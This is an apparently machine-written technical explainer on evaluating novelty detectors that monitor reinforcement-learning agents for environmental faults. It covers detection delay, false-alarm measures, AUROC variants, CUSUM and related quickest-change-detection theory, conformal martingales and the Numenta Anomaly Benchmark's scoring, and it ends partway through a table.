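# Scoring novelty detectors on agent trajectories: detection delay, false alarms, and accuracy per step and per episode

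## What is measured when a detector watches an agent

A novelty detector is a program that monitors an agent and raises an alarm when the agent's surroundings or hardware change. The agent may be a robot, a vehicle or the player in a video game. It follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. The policy is usually learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Policies tend to work well in the conditions they were trained in but can fail badly when a sensor breaks, a motor jams or the ground turns slippery. A timely alarm lets a person or a safer controller take over. Researchers study this problem mainly under the names out-of-distribution detection, anomaly detection and change detection.

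A useful detector raises an alarm soon after a change and none before it, but these aims conflict. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay and also causes more false alarms. Researchers measure this trade-off in several ways, which can give opposite rankings of the same two detectors, even over only forty time steps.

### Episodes, onsets and alarms

An agent acts in episodes, such as one landing, one game or one delivery. At each time step it observes a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to its next state. The record of all the steps in an episode is a trajectory. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses a simulated moon lander whose state is eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, spin and whether each leg touches the ground). At each step the lander can fire one of three engines or none. Each episode lasts 500 steps. The lander flies normally for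 the first 166, and then the researchers interfere, for example by making the engines repeat an old command regardless of the policy's output.

The onset is the step at which the fault begins. Researchers who inject the fault themselves know the onset exactly, so they can measure how many steps later the detector raises an alarm. An episode with a fault is called perturbed, and one without a fault is called clean. In a perturbed episode, the steps before the onset are also clean.

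The detector reads the trajectory and gives each step an anomaly score, which is higher when there is more evidence of a change. Detectors compute this score in different ways. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) scores a step by how badly an ensemble of learned models of the environment predicts the next state. CUSUM, a much older rule, adds up evidence over time, resetting to zero whenever the total would turn negative. A detector can be judged without knowing how it works, because the calculations use only its scores and the onset of the change.

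*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) counts an alarm at every step whose score equals or exceeds a threshold. For most detectors, the threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from clean episodes. About 5% of clean steps therefore raise an alarm, which turns out to be very lax.

Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset to the first alarm at or after it. An alarm on the onset step has a delay of 0, although *A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) adds one, so that the same alarm has a delay of 1. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts from the first step on which the change is observable, which can be later than the onset if the agent cannot see the change at first.

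There are two basic measures of false alarms. The per-step false alarm rate is the share of steps without an anomaly on which the alarm is on. Danesh and Fern (2021) report this rate in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. The per-episode false alarm rate is the share of episodes without an anomaly that have at least one alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) fix this rate in advance when they set a threshold in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. In statistical theory, the preferred measure is the average run length, the mean number of steps to the first false alarm when nothing ever changes.

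### Accuracy without a threshold

Delay and false alarms both depend on the threshold, and a detector can look poor merely because somebody set its threshold badly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes that dependence. The curve plots the share of anomalous items above the threshold against the share of clean items above it, for every possible threshold. The area under it has a simpler reading, which *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives in the standard form:

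AUROC = P(anomalous score > clean score) + ½ P(anomalous score = clean score)

AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn anomalous item scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one, with ties counting half. It is 1 when every anomalous item scores higher than every clean one, 0.5 when the scores are uninformative, and 0 when the ranking is completely reversed.

The definition does not specify what an item is. In per-step AUROC, the items are single time steps. One can pool the steps of all episodes and compare every anomalous step with every clean step, or compute a separate AUROC for each trajectory and average the results, as Danesh and Fern do. The second method excludes clean episodes, because they contain no anomalous steps and AUROC is undefined when one class is absent. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) suggests using ½ for undefined values for convenience,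 but that would only pull the average towards chance.

Per-episode AUROC treats each episode as one item and scores it with a single number, usually the highest score in the episode. That number is enough to determine whether the detector would have raised an alarm, because an episode contains at least one alarm exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold.

### Two detectors and forty steps

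As an example, two detectors score four episodes of 10 steps each. Two episodes are clean, and the other two are perturbed, with the fault's onset at step 6. Detector A scores 5 on every step from the onset on and 1 on every normal step, except for a single 9 in each clean episode. Detector B scores 9 on step 8 of each perturbed episode, the third step of the fault, and 1 on all other steps.

The 10 anomalous steps and 30 clean steps form 300 pairs. A gives every anomalous step a 5, which is higher than the 28 clean steps that score 1 and lower than the two that score 9, so it ranks 280 of the 300 pairs correctly, or 0.93. B gives two anomalous steps a 9, which is higher than all 30 clean steps, so it ranks 60 pairs correctly. The other eight anomalous steps tie with all 30 clean steps, and each of those 240 ties counts as half, which adds 120. B's total is 180 out of 300, or 0.60.

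When each episode is scored by its maximum step score, A gives the clean episodes 9 and the perturbed episodes 5, so it ranks every pair incorrectly. B gives the clean episodes 1 and the perturbed episodes 9, so it ranks every pair correctly. With the threshold at 3, A alarms on the onset step in both perturbed episodes but also raises one false alarm in each clean episode. B alarms two steps after onset and raises no false alarms.

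| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step AUROC, all steps pooled | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Per-step AUROC, per perturbed episode, then averaged | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Per-episode AUROC, by maximum | 0 | 1 |
| Detection delay, threshold 3 | 0 steps | 2 steps |
| Per-step false alarm rate, threshold 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Per-episode false alarm rate, threshold 3 | 100% | 0% |

If every alarm stops the machine, A is useless, because any threshold low enough to catch the fault also triggers alarms on the stray 9s. B has a lower per-step AUROC than A because it flags only one of the five steps of each fault. Two of the missed steps come before its alarm and make up its delay of 2. The other two come after the alarm, when few operators would mind the misses.

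A does better than B if an alarm requires two consecutive scores above 3. A's stray 9s then cause no false alarms and its delay rises to 1 step, while B never alarms. Per-step AUROC reflected information in A's scores that a threshold on single steps failed to use. Per-step AUROC evaluates the scores alone, whereas delay and false alarms also depend on the rule that turns scores into alarms.

Even at a fixed threshold, "false alarm rate" can mean different things. Two further definitions come from work on concept drift, the study of data streams whose patterns shift over time. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, divide the false alarms by all alarms, leaving out repeats for the same change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts false alarms per unit of time. Detector A at threshold 3 therefore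 has four correct false alarm rates: 6.7% of clean steps, 100% of clean episodes, 50% of alarms, and 5 per hundred steps.

### Pooling steps or averaging episodes

A's two per-step figures, 0.93 pooled and 1.00 averaged, differ because the pooled figure uses all 300 pairs, while the averaged figure uses only the 50 that join two steps of the same episode (5 times 5 in each of two perturbed episodes). The other 250 pairs join steps of different episodes. *Look Inside Each Video* (Song and Lee, 2026) shows that pooled AUROC is exactly the weighted average of the AUROC over these two groups. For A, that is one sixth of 1.00 plus five sixths of 0.92.

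In larger test sets, same-episode pairs have almost no weight. Song and Lee study detectors that mark unusual events in video, a closely related task with frames instead of steps. On four common benchmarks, only 0.071% to 0.388% of the pairs came from the same video. They then trained classifiers that give every frame of a video the same score, so the scores cannot show when the event happens. The best of these classifiers reached a pooled AUROC between 81% and 97%, depending on the benchmark.

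The same thing happens in the forty steps. Suppose a detector scores 5 throughout the perturbed episodes, including the steps before onset, and 1 throughout the clean ones. Its AUROC is 0.83 when pooled across episodes but 0.50 when computed within each episode, and its alarm comes on five steps before onset. Some real models also changed places in the ranking when Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, moved from pooled to within-video comparison with the scores unchanged.

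Averaging has drawbacks too. It gave A a perfect 1.00 because it leaves out the clean episodes, where all of A's false alarms are. It also in effect allows each episode its own threshold, while a detector in service normally has one threshold for all of them. Only comparisons across episodes test whether a score of 5 means the same thing in one episode as in another. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) compares the two computations on people's repetitions of physical exercises and concludes of pooled and within-person AUROC that "neither is universally the correct deployment metric."

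Comparing the steps after onset with the steps before it has another weakness because many scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. One remedy is to use matched-time negatives, which are clean scores taken at the same time steps from an unperturbed copy of the episode.

### From false alarms per step to false alarms per episode

Suppose the alarm comes on at a clean step with probability a, independently of every other step. A clean step is silent with probability 1 − a, and n clean steps are all silent with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

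1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

OOD-RL-Bench has 166 clean steps before the onset. If the false alarm rate per step, a, is 5%, only 0.95^166 of episodes, or about two in ten thousand, would reach the onset without a false alarm. To hold the share of episodes with a false alarm to 5%, a would have to be 1 − 0.95^(1/166), which is about 0.03%, or one clean step in roughly 3,200.

Real scores are not independent from one step to the next. A lander that is tilting oddly now will still be tilting oddly a moment later, and many detectors average their scores over a window, which makes neighbouring scores even more correlated. False alarms therefore come in runs, so the same number of alarm steps falls into fewer episodes and the per-episode rate drops below the value the formula gives. If false alarms came in blocks of 20 steps, 166 steps would hold about eight independent blocks, and a 5% per-step rate would put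 a false alarm in about a third of the episodes. In the extreme case where the alarm is either on or off for a whole episode, the per-step and per-episode rates are equal.

However the steps in an episode depend on one another, the per-episode false-alarm rate is at most n times the average per-step rate, where n is the number of steps. In a 166-step episode, a threshold that limits false alarms to 0.03% of clean steps therefore keeps the per-episode rate to about 5%, but it may be much stricter than necessary. Running clean episodes and counting those with an alarm measures the per-episode rate directly. Nasvytis and colleagues do essentially this. They take the maximum accumulated score in each held-out clean episode and set the threshold so that the desired share of these maxima exceeds it. This requires many clean episodes. Twenty are too few to estimate a 5% rate reliably, because a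 detector with exactly that rate would raise no false alarms in about 36% of such tests.

### An alarm that ignores the data

A delay in steps means little without something to compare it with. Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban (2010), in *Targeted Event Detection*, propose a monkey that pays no attention to the data and raises an alarm with a fixed probability at each step. The monkey's expected delay is easy to derive. Call the probability p. The delay is at least 1 if the onset step is silent, which has probability 1 − p. It is at least 2 if the next step is silent too, which has probability (1 − p)², and so on. The mean of a count is the sum of these probabilities:

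(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = (1 − p)/p

A detector that raises an alarm at random on 5% of steps has a mean delay of 0.95/0.05, or 19 steps. A detector with a per-step false alarm rate of 5% and a mean delay of 25 steps is therefore slower than random alarms at the same rate, even though 25 steps may look short in an episode of 500.

| Alarm probability per step | Episodes with an alarm in 166 clean steps | Mean delay of a random alarm |
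|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.98% | 19 steps |
| 1% | 81% | 99 steps |
| 0.1% | 15% | 999 steps |
| 0.031% | 5% | about 3,240 steps |

Stuetzle and colleagues also apply the false-alarm formula to correct detections. They count an event as detected if at least one alarm falls within a tolerance window of W steps after its onset. A detector that raises alarms at random, with probability p at each step, therefore detects an event with probability 1 − (1 − p)^W. With p = 5% and a window of 20 steps, it detects 64% of events.

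A real statistical test can do worse than the monkey. In one simulation by Stuetzle and colleagues, the normal and anomalous data have the same mean and variance but differently shaped distributions. A standard test on the last 20 observations did barely better than the monkey at very low false alarm rates and worse at moderate ones, even though the test has some power to tell the two distributions apart. The cause was dependence between successive windows, which share most of their data. This makes alarms come in runs, and the second and later alarms of a run earn no credit. When the researchers removed the dependence by drawing fresh data for every step, the same test did better than the monkey throughout.

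This makes the monkey a slightly unfair baseline when false alarms are counted per step. An alarm that ignores the data but comes in blocks of 20 steps, each block on with probability 5%, has the same per-step rate as the monkey and a mean delay of about 380 steps, if the onset coincides with the start of a block. It also raises false alarms in far fewer clean episodes. A detector with a longer delay than the monkey at an equal per-step false alarm rate might therefore have a shorter delay at an equal per-episode rate.

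### Alarms before the onset

Suppose the novelty begins at step 6 of a 10-step episode, and the detector raises alarms at steps 3 and 8. There are three ways to score this.

The scorer can ignore the early alarm. The delay is then 2 steps, and the alarm at step 3 counts only toward a separate false alarm rate, if it counts at all. Mittag and colleagues measure delay this way in OOD-RL-Bench. The rule keeps every episode in the average, and it suits an alarm that a person can check and dismiss. However, a detector whose alarm is always on gets a delay of 0 in every episode. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) similarly notes that a method finds every change if it reports one at every time step, and has no false alarms if it never reports any, so detection rates and false alarm rates must be read together.

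The scorer can instead void any episode in which the detector raises an alarm before the novelty begins. In *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed where an agent works through a series of physical puzzles that change character at some point, a trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent first reports novelty after the change. A detector that always raises an alarm therefore gets no credit. This rule fits settings where the first alarm ends the mission, but it is severe on long episodes. With an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and 166 steps before the onset, almost every episode is void. A detector that raises alarms at random at that rate would still have a mean delay of 19 steps in the remaining episodes, because its alarms don't depend on earlier steps, but there would be very few episodes to average.

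The third way is to count the early alarm as a detection, with a delay of 0 or even −3. Per-episode AUROC routinely does this when each episode's score is its maximum over all steps. In a perturbed episode, that includes the steps before the onset, so a stray high score at step 3 makes the episode look correctly detected. Taking the maximum only from the onset onward would avoid this, but the clean episodes would then need the same cut, because a maximum over more steps tends to be higher.

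Scoring also needs a rule for alarms that follow the first detection. Iovine and colleagues observe that most earlier work on drift either ignored these alarms or counted them as false. They label further alarms within a fixed window after the onset as repeated, and count them neither for nor against the detector. In the forty-step example, detector A keeps its alarm on for all five steps of each fault. Counting the later alarms as false would add eight false alarms to the two it already had.

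### Episodes without an alarm

When no alarm follows the onset, there is no delay to record, so an evaluation must decide how to treat the miss when averaging delays. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues enter the time left in the episode, which is 334 steps for an onset at step 166 of 500. This is a censored delay, meaning the true delay is at least that long, but how much longer is unknown. Nasvytis and colleagues enter the maximum episode length. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* averages over detected changes only and leaves misses to other measures.

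The rule for scoring missed detections can reverse a comparison. Suppose ten perturbed episodes each have 334 steps left after onset. One detector alarms after 10 steps in six of them and misses the other four, while a slower one alarms after 100 steps in all ten. Averaged over detections only, the first detector's mean delay is 10 steps and the second's is 100. If delays are censored, so that each miss counts as the 334 remaining steps, the first detector's mean rises to 140, which is worse than the second's. If each miss counts as the full episode length of 500, it rises to 206. Censoring also makes the result depend on when the experimenter ends the episode. Had the episodes stopped 150 steps after onset, the same alarms would have given the first detector a mean of 66, again better than the second's 100.

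A censored mean can't exceed the value entered for a miss, so it understates the delay of a detector that rarely alarms. The random alarm at 0.031% a step has a true mean delay of about 3,240 steps, but entering each miss as 334 steps lowers the mean to 317. A censored mean this close to its ceiling mainly reflects how often the detector misses.

Reporting the misses separately avoids most of this, although detectors are harder to rank on three numbers than on one. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) tests a detector that recognises ships by small peculiarities of their radio transmitters and should raise an alarm when an unknown ship transmits. Each trial is 50 transmissions long. At the main setting, the detector raised a false alarm in 5.1% of trials with genuine ships and caught 86.4% of the unknown ships, with a median delay of 16.4 transmissions among those it caught. A lower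 threshold cut the median delay to 5.8 transmissions but raised false alarms to 13.8% of trials. A much higher threshold reduced false alarms to 1.0% but missed 37% of the unknown ships.

A tolerance window like the one Stuetzle and colleagues use instead counts a late alarm as a miss. This makes sense when an alarm is worthless after a certain time, but the result then depends on the length of the window. If the window covers only the onset step and the next one, detector B misses both faults despite its perfect per-episode AUROC and absence of false alarms.

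## Quickest change detection: delay at a fixed rate of false alarms

Statisticians encountered the trade-off between delay and false alarms in factories, where inspectors plotted successive measurements to detect when a machine went wrong. Their theory, quickest change detection, replaces episodes with an endless stream of observations. A detector then has unlimited time to notice a change, so there is no need to assign a delay to missed changes. The task is to find the detector with the shortest delay among those whose average run length before a false alarm is at least some chosen value.

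In the classical version, observations are drawn independently from one known distribution before the onset and from another known distribution from the onset on. Only the time of the onset is unknown. Few agents fit this description, but it allows exact results on the shortest achievable delay.

### CUSUM step by step

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. Earlier control charts compared each measurement with fixed limits and took no account of the ones before it, which is simple but slow for small changes. CUSUM keeps a running total of evidence. The evidence in an observation x is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₀ is the probability density before the change and f₁ the density after it. The logarithm is positive when x fits the changed distribution better and negative when x fits the normal one better. The total W starts at 0, and Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012),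 in *Quickest Change Detection*, write its update as

W ← max(0, W + log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

The alarm comes when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose the observations have variance 1 and their mean shifts from 0 to 1. The logarithm is then x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2, or x − ½. Before the change, normal observations of 0.3, 1.4 and −0.6 take W to 0, 0.9 and back to 0. After the change, observations of 1.8, 0.2, 2.3, 1.1 and 1.6 take W to 1.3, 1.0, 2.8, 3.4 and 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes on the fifth step of the change, a delay of 4. The run length at that threshold is about 340 steps. A detector that looks at one observation at a time would need a threshold of about 2.75 to match that run length, and none of the five observations reaches 2.75.

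Normal observations lower W by half a point per step on average. Without the reset at zero, 100 normal steps would leave W near −50, and after the change it would take about 100 steps to return to zero.

### Which delay to minimise

A detector's mean delay depends on when the change begins and on the observations that came before it. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, took the worst case over both. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, took the worst onset but averaged over the histories in which the detector had not yet raised an alarm. If T is the step of the first alarm and n the onset, the two criteria are

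Lorden: the maximum over n and over x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ of E[max(T − n, 0) | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁]

Pollak: the maximum over n of E[T − n | T ≥ n]

Lorden's delay is never shorter than Pollak's, and it can be much longer. For example, if a detector averages the last ten observations, an extremely low value just before the onset would keep the average down for most of the next ten steps. Lorden's criterion counts the resulting delay in full, while Pollak's weights it by how often such a history occurs.

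For CUSUM the two delays are equal. W is never below zero, so the mean delay is longest when W starts at zero, as it does when the change is present from the first step. Simulating that case is therefore enough to measure CUSUM's worst-case delay.

Moustakides interpreted the two criteria in *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008). Lorden's applies when the onset may depend on the data observed so far, as if an opponent watching the data chose it. A robot joint that fails under an unusually heavy load is closer to this case. Pollak's applies when the opponent knows the detector but can't see the data. Injecting a fault at a fixed step is closer to this second case, except that the benchmark then measures only one onset.

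Lorden showed that CUSUM is optimal by his criterion in the limit of very long run lengths. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that no detector has a shorter Lorden delay than CUSUM at any run length. The optimum under Pollak's criterion was harder to find. Pollak found a rule whose delay exceeds the optimum by an amount that shrinks to zero as the run length grows, and Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, characterised the optimum at every finite run length. It sometimes improves on the best older rules, but usually only slightly. In Tajer's calculations for Gaussian mean shifts at a run length of 10, the gain reached about 2%.

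All of these results require independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. If the true shift differs from the one a CUSUM was built for, the CUSUM can be slower than other detectors. At a run length of 1,000, a CUSUM built for a shift of 1 has a mean delay of about 1.6 steps when the true shift is 3, while a plain threshold on single observations takes 1.2. If the true shift is 0.5, its running total has no upward drift and reaches the threshold only through random fluctuation, after about 38 steps, whereas a CUSUM built for that shift needs about 30.

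Even when the detectors use the right distributions, their ranking can depend on when the change occurs. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, the main alternative to CUSUM, sums the likelihood ratios for every possible onset, while CUSUM uses only the largest. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, CUSUM has the shorter mean delay for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones. A benchmark with a single onset can't show whether the ranking changes with onset.

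A. N. Shiryaev avoided worst cases by giving the onset a probability distribution. As Karunamuni and Zhang (1996), in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, summarise his solution, the prior is geometric, so a change that has not yet happened begins at the next step with a fixed probability ρ. The detector tracks the probability p that the change has already begun. At each step it first raises p to q = p + (1 − p)ρ, to allow for a new onset, and then applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood ratio L of the new observation:

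p ← qL / (qL + 1 − q)

An alarm when p reaches a fixed level gives the shortest mean delay for a given probability of an alarm before the onset.

A detector with a prior on the onset time can ignore the observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a rule that raises an alarm as soon as the onset has almost certainly passed under that prior. In a benchmark that injects every fault at step 166, a timer set to that step would have a delay of 0 and no alarms before the onset.

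### The price of fewer false alarms

The delay formula needs two quantities, the height W has to climb and its speed.

The threshold's height comes from the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R, which starts at 0 and updates as R ← (1 + R)L. When nothing has changed, L averages 1, so R grows by 1 per step on average. Its mean value at the first alarm therefore equals the mean number of steps before that alarm, counting the alarm step. If an alarm requires R to reach γ, the average run length is at least γ. CUSUM with a threshold of log γ never alarms earlier than this rule, so its average run length is also at least γ.

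The speed is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, the mean of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) when x comes from the changed distribution. It measures how much evidence an average observation gives once the change has begun. For a shift of μ with unit variance it is μ²/2, or 0.5 for a shift of 1. Dividing height by speed gives

delay ≈ log(average run length) / KL

For a run length of 1,000, the delay is 6.9/0.5, or about 14 steps. Each tenfold increase in run length adds 2.3/0.5, or about 4.6 steps. Halving the shift to 0.5 quadruples the delay. To first order, no detector with the same run length has a shorter delay.

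The formula omits a constant that matters at these sizes. The table compares the formula with the mean delays of three detectors, calculated for the shift from 0 to 1 when the change is present from the first step.

| Average run length | Random alarm | Threshold on single observations | CUSUM | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 54 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 304 | 14 | 18 |

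The formula overestimates the delay by more than four steps throughout, but its slope is right. Shiryaev's rule has nearly the same slope. In simulations that Veeravalli and Banerjee report for this shift, with ρ = 0.01, cutting the probability of a false alarm from 0.56% to 0.056% raised the mean delay from 13.9 to 18.6 steps.

This is why statisticians compare curves of delay against run length, or at least delays at the same run length. A delay of about 10 steps could come from CUSUM at a run length of 1,000 or from the single-observation threshold at a run length of 100, with ten times as many false alarms. The two would look equal in a table that listed only delays. They would also have the same per-step AUROC, 0.76, if it were computed on the observations themselves.

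### Why a long run length can hide early alarms

An average run length of 1,000 does not guarantee few false alarms in an episode with 166 clean steps, because early alarms can still be frequent. A detector that alarms at step 1 half the time and at step 1,999 otherwise has a mean run length of exactly 1,000, but it raises a false alarm in half of all episodes. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives a smaller version of this example and a more realistic one, a chart for the Gaussian shift with an average run length of 100. The chart's alarm threshold is 1.28 for the first observation, which gives a 10% chance of a false alarm, and 2.36 for all later ones.

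If the change is present from step 1, the lenient start lets the chart detect it immediately 39% of the time, compared with 9.2% for a constant threshold with the same run length. The chart's worst-case delay is slightly longer, at 10.5 steps instead of 9.8. The chart would look excellent on a benchmark that had very early onsets and reported only the run length.

Ramdas studies a class of detectors that rule this out. An e-detector is a non-negative running score whose mean, when nothing has changed, is never more than the mean number of steps taken, whenever one chooses to stop. With a threshold of b, its average run length is at least b, and in addition

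P(false alarm by step t) ≤ t/b

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic meets the definition because it grows by 1 per normal step. The same limit applies to CUSUM with a threshold of log b. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) also adds limits at fixed times, because the run length alone allows false alarms to cluster at the start.

In practice, many detectors with high thresholds raise false alarms at a nearly constant rate. A run length of 1,000 then gives a false alarm in about 15% of 166-step episodes, close to the limit of 16.6%. To guarantee a false alarm in at most 5% of episodes, an e-detector needs b = 166/0.05 = 3,320. By the delay formula, this adds only 2.4 steps to the delay at a run length of 1,000, because this change is easy to see.

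### Detectors that learn what is normal

In most applications nobody knows f₀ or f₁. If f₁ belongs to a family with a few parameters, the detector can estimate them from the data at each step. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that this achieves the same first-order delay as knowing f₁, though the detector generally has to store past observations.

Conformal methods also don't need f₀. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) ranks each new observation's score among all the scores so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, these ranks are evenly spread. The detector starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the ranks will not be evenly spread. Each bet multiplies the capital by a factor that averages 1 as long as nothing changes. The running capital is called a conformal test martingale. If nothing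 changes, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so a detector that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

This limit holds however long the stream runs, so it covers an episode of any length. It differs from an average run length because a detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A detector that may never raise one therefore has an infinite average run length.

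The guarantee does not limit the delay. Vovk and colleagues tested alarms on a stream of wines that switched from white to red, using the errors of models trained to predict wine quality. Under the same 1% guarantee, the median delay was 55 wines with the signed errors of a neural network and 720 with the absolute errors of a support vector regression.

Long normal periods also delay detection, because the capital shrinks while nothing happens and the detector has to regain it after the change. CUSUM's reset solves this problem, so Vovk and colleagues built conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts as well. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) had reported experiments with delays comparable to those of detectors that had imprecise knowledge of both distributions. However, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change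 detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the standard conformal detectors can be very slow. Their method starts a fresh bet at every step and combines the bets with weights. It controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm if the weights add up to at most 1, and the run length if every weight equals 1.

| Detector | Assumption about the data | False alarm guarantee | Delay for an onset at step T |
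|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Independent, both distributions known | Run length at least γ | log γ / KL |
| Conformal test martingale | Exchangeable until the change | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most α | Can grow in proportion to T |
| Conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts | Exchangeable until the change | Run length at least γ | Can grow as √γ |
| Restarted bets, weights adding up to at most 1 | Independent, both distributions unknown | Chance of ever raising a false alarm at most α | log T / KL |
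| Restarted bets, all weights 1 | Independent, both distributions unknown | Run length at least γ | log γ / KL |

In a simulation by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, with a mean shift of 1.2 and a 5% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350, with the largest reduction for the latest changes. The last row of the table has the same delay formula as CUSUM, so to first order, not knowing either distribution adds no delay. This holds only for late changes, because the detector must learn what is normal from the stream itself and has little data to learn from if the change comes early.

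*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) also leaves both distributions unknown but requires them to belong to a stated class. Its detectors offer either type of guarantee, again depending on the weights. One example, somewhat closer to the agent setting, is a change in the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one.

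### When actions shape the data

An agent's observations are not independent of one another, and they also depend on its actions, which depend on earlier observations.

CUSUM's false alarm guarantee can be extended to observations that depend on earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension by Tze Leung Lai that replaces each observation's density with its density given everything observed before it. The likelihood ratio still averages 1 before the change, so a threshold of log γ still gives an average of at least γ steps before a false alarm.

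The agent's policy drops out of the calculation. The probability of one step is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, times the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. A fault in the environment changes only the second factor. If the detector has access to everything the policy uses, the first factor is the same before and after the change and cancels, which leaves

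log(P₁(s′ | s, a) / P₀(s′ | s, a))

Computing the likelihood ratio still requires P₀, which a learned model only approximates. If the model is overconfident, the ratio can average more than 1 on normal steps, and the run length can fall far below γ. Researchers who test CUSUM on reinforcement learning agents, including Danesh and Fern, run it on anomaly scores instead of likelihood ratios, so the guarantee no longer applies and they have to measure false alarms on clean episodes.

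The delay formula is more fragile because Lai's result requires the average evidence per step to settle at a constant after the change, regardless of what came before. This average replaces the KL divergence in the formula, and for an agent it depends on the policy. Suppose a weak engine shifts the prediction error by one standard deviation, but only on steps when the engine fires. If it fires on every step, the average is 0.5 and the formula gives a delay of 14 steps at a run length of 1,000. If it fires on one step in five, the average is 0.1 and the delay is 69 steps. If the policy stops using the engine after the fault, the detector gets no more evidence and may never raise an alarm. A delay measured in a benchmark therefore depends on both the detector and the policy.

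Conformal detectors work less well, because the observations in a normal landing are not exchangeable. The lander's height falls steadily, so a detector that ranked the heights would soon raise a false alarm. Ranking the prediction errors of a dynamics model works better if those errors behave like independent noise. But a learned model tends to make larger errors in states that were rare in training, and if those states come late in an episode, the errors also drift upwards.

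Whole clean episodes are exchangeable if they start independently and the policy stays fixed. Conformal methods for robots use this to set alarm limits from complete successful runs. For per-step guarantees, the Markov chain detector of Saha and Ramdas is a more natural fit, because a fixed policy that acts on the full state turns agent and environment into a Markov chain. But a transition matrix requires a finite list of states, and the moon lander's position, speed and tilt vary continuously.

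## Time-series benchmarks: scores that fall as the alarm comes later

Quickest change detection fixes the rate of false alarms and then compares delays. Designers of benchmarks for time series, such as a server's processor load or a machine's temperature, wanted a single number that covers both. The best-known such benchmark is the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), from Numenta, a company with its own anomaly detector. Lavin and Ahmad (2015) introduced it in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* because the usual scores, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies that the detector finds), take no account of time.

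### How the Numenta score works

NAB has 58 files with about 365,000 measurements, many of them from servers, industrial machines and social media. People marked the anomalies by hand, except where the cause was already known. Detectors learn from the first 15% of each file, which does not count towards the score.

Lavin and Ahmad put a window around each anomaly, centred on the marked step. The window's length is 10% of the file's length divided by the number of anomalies in the file, so a file of 2,000 measurements with two anomalies has two windows of 100 steps. The first alarm in a window counts as the detection, and later alarms in that window don't change the score. An alarm outside every window is a false alarm, and a window without an alarm is a miss.

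The credit for an alarm depends on its position y, which is −1 at the start of the window and 0 at the end. The paper prints the formula as

σ(y) = (A_TP − A_FP) / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

where A_TP is the weight of a correct alarm and A_FP, a negative number, the weight of a false one. The paper also states that the credit is zero at the end of the window, which is true only if the weights are 1 and −1. Its own worked example implies a false alarm weight of 0.11 in the standard setting. With that weight, the printed formula would give a correct alarm 0.03 in the middle of the window and −0.45 at the end. NAB's code has a constant 2 in place of the difference and applies the weights afterwards:

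credit = 2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

This version fits the paper's description and is the one people normally use. The value turns negative after the end of the window and falls towards −1. The penalty for a false alarm is this value multiplied by 0.11, so a false alarm soon after a window lowers the score less than one far from any window.

The last step is to rescale the total S, so that a detector that never alarms gets 0 and one that alarms on the first step of every window, with no false alarms, gets 100:

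score = 100 × (S − S_never) / (S_perfect − S_never)

The table applies both formulas to a single 100-step window. It assumes that a miss costs 1 point, the largest penalty the paper allows.

| First alarm in the window | Credit | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Step 25 | 0.95 | 98 |
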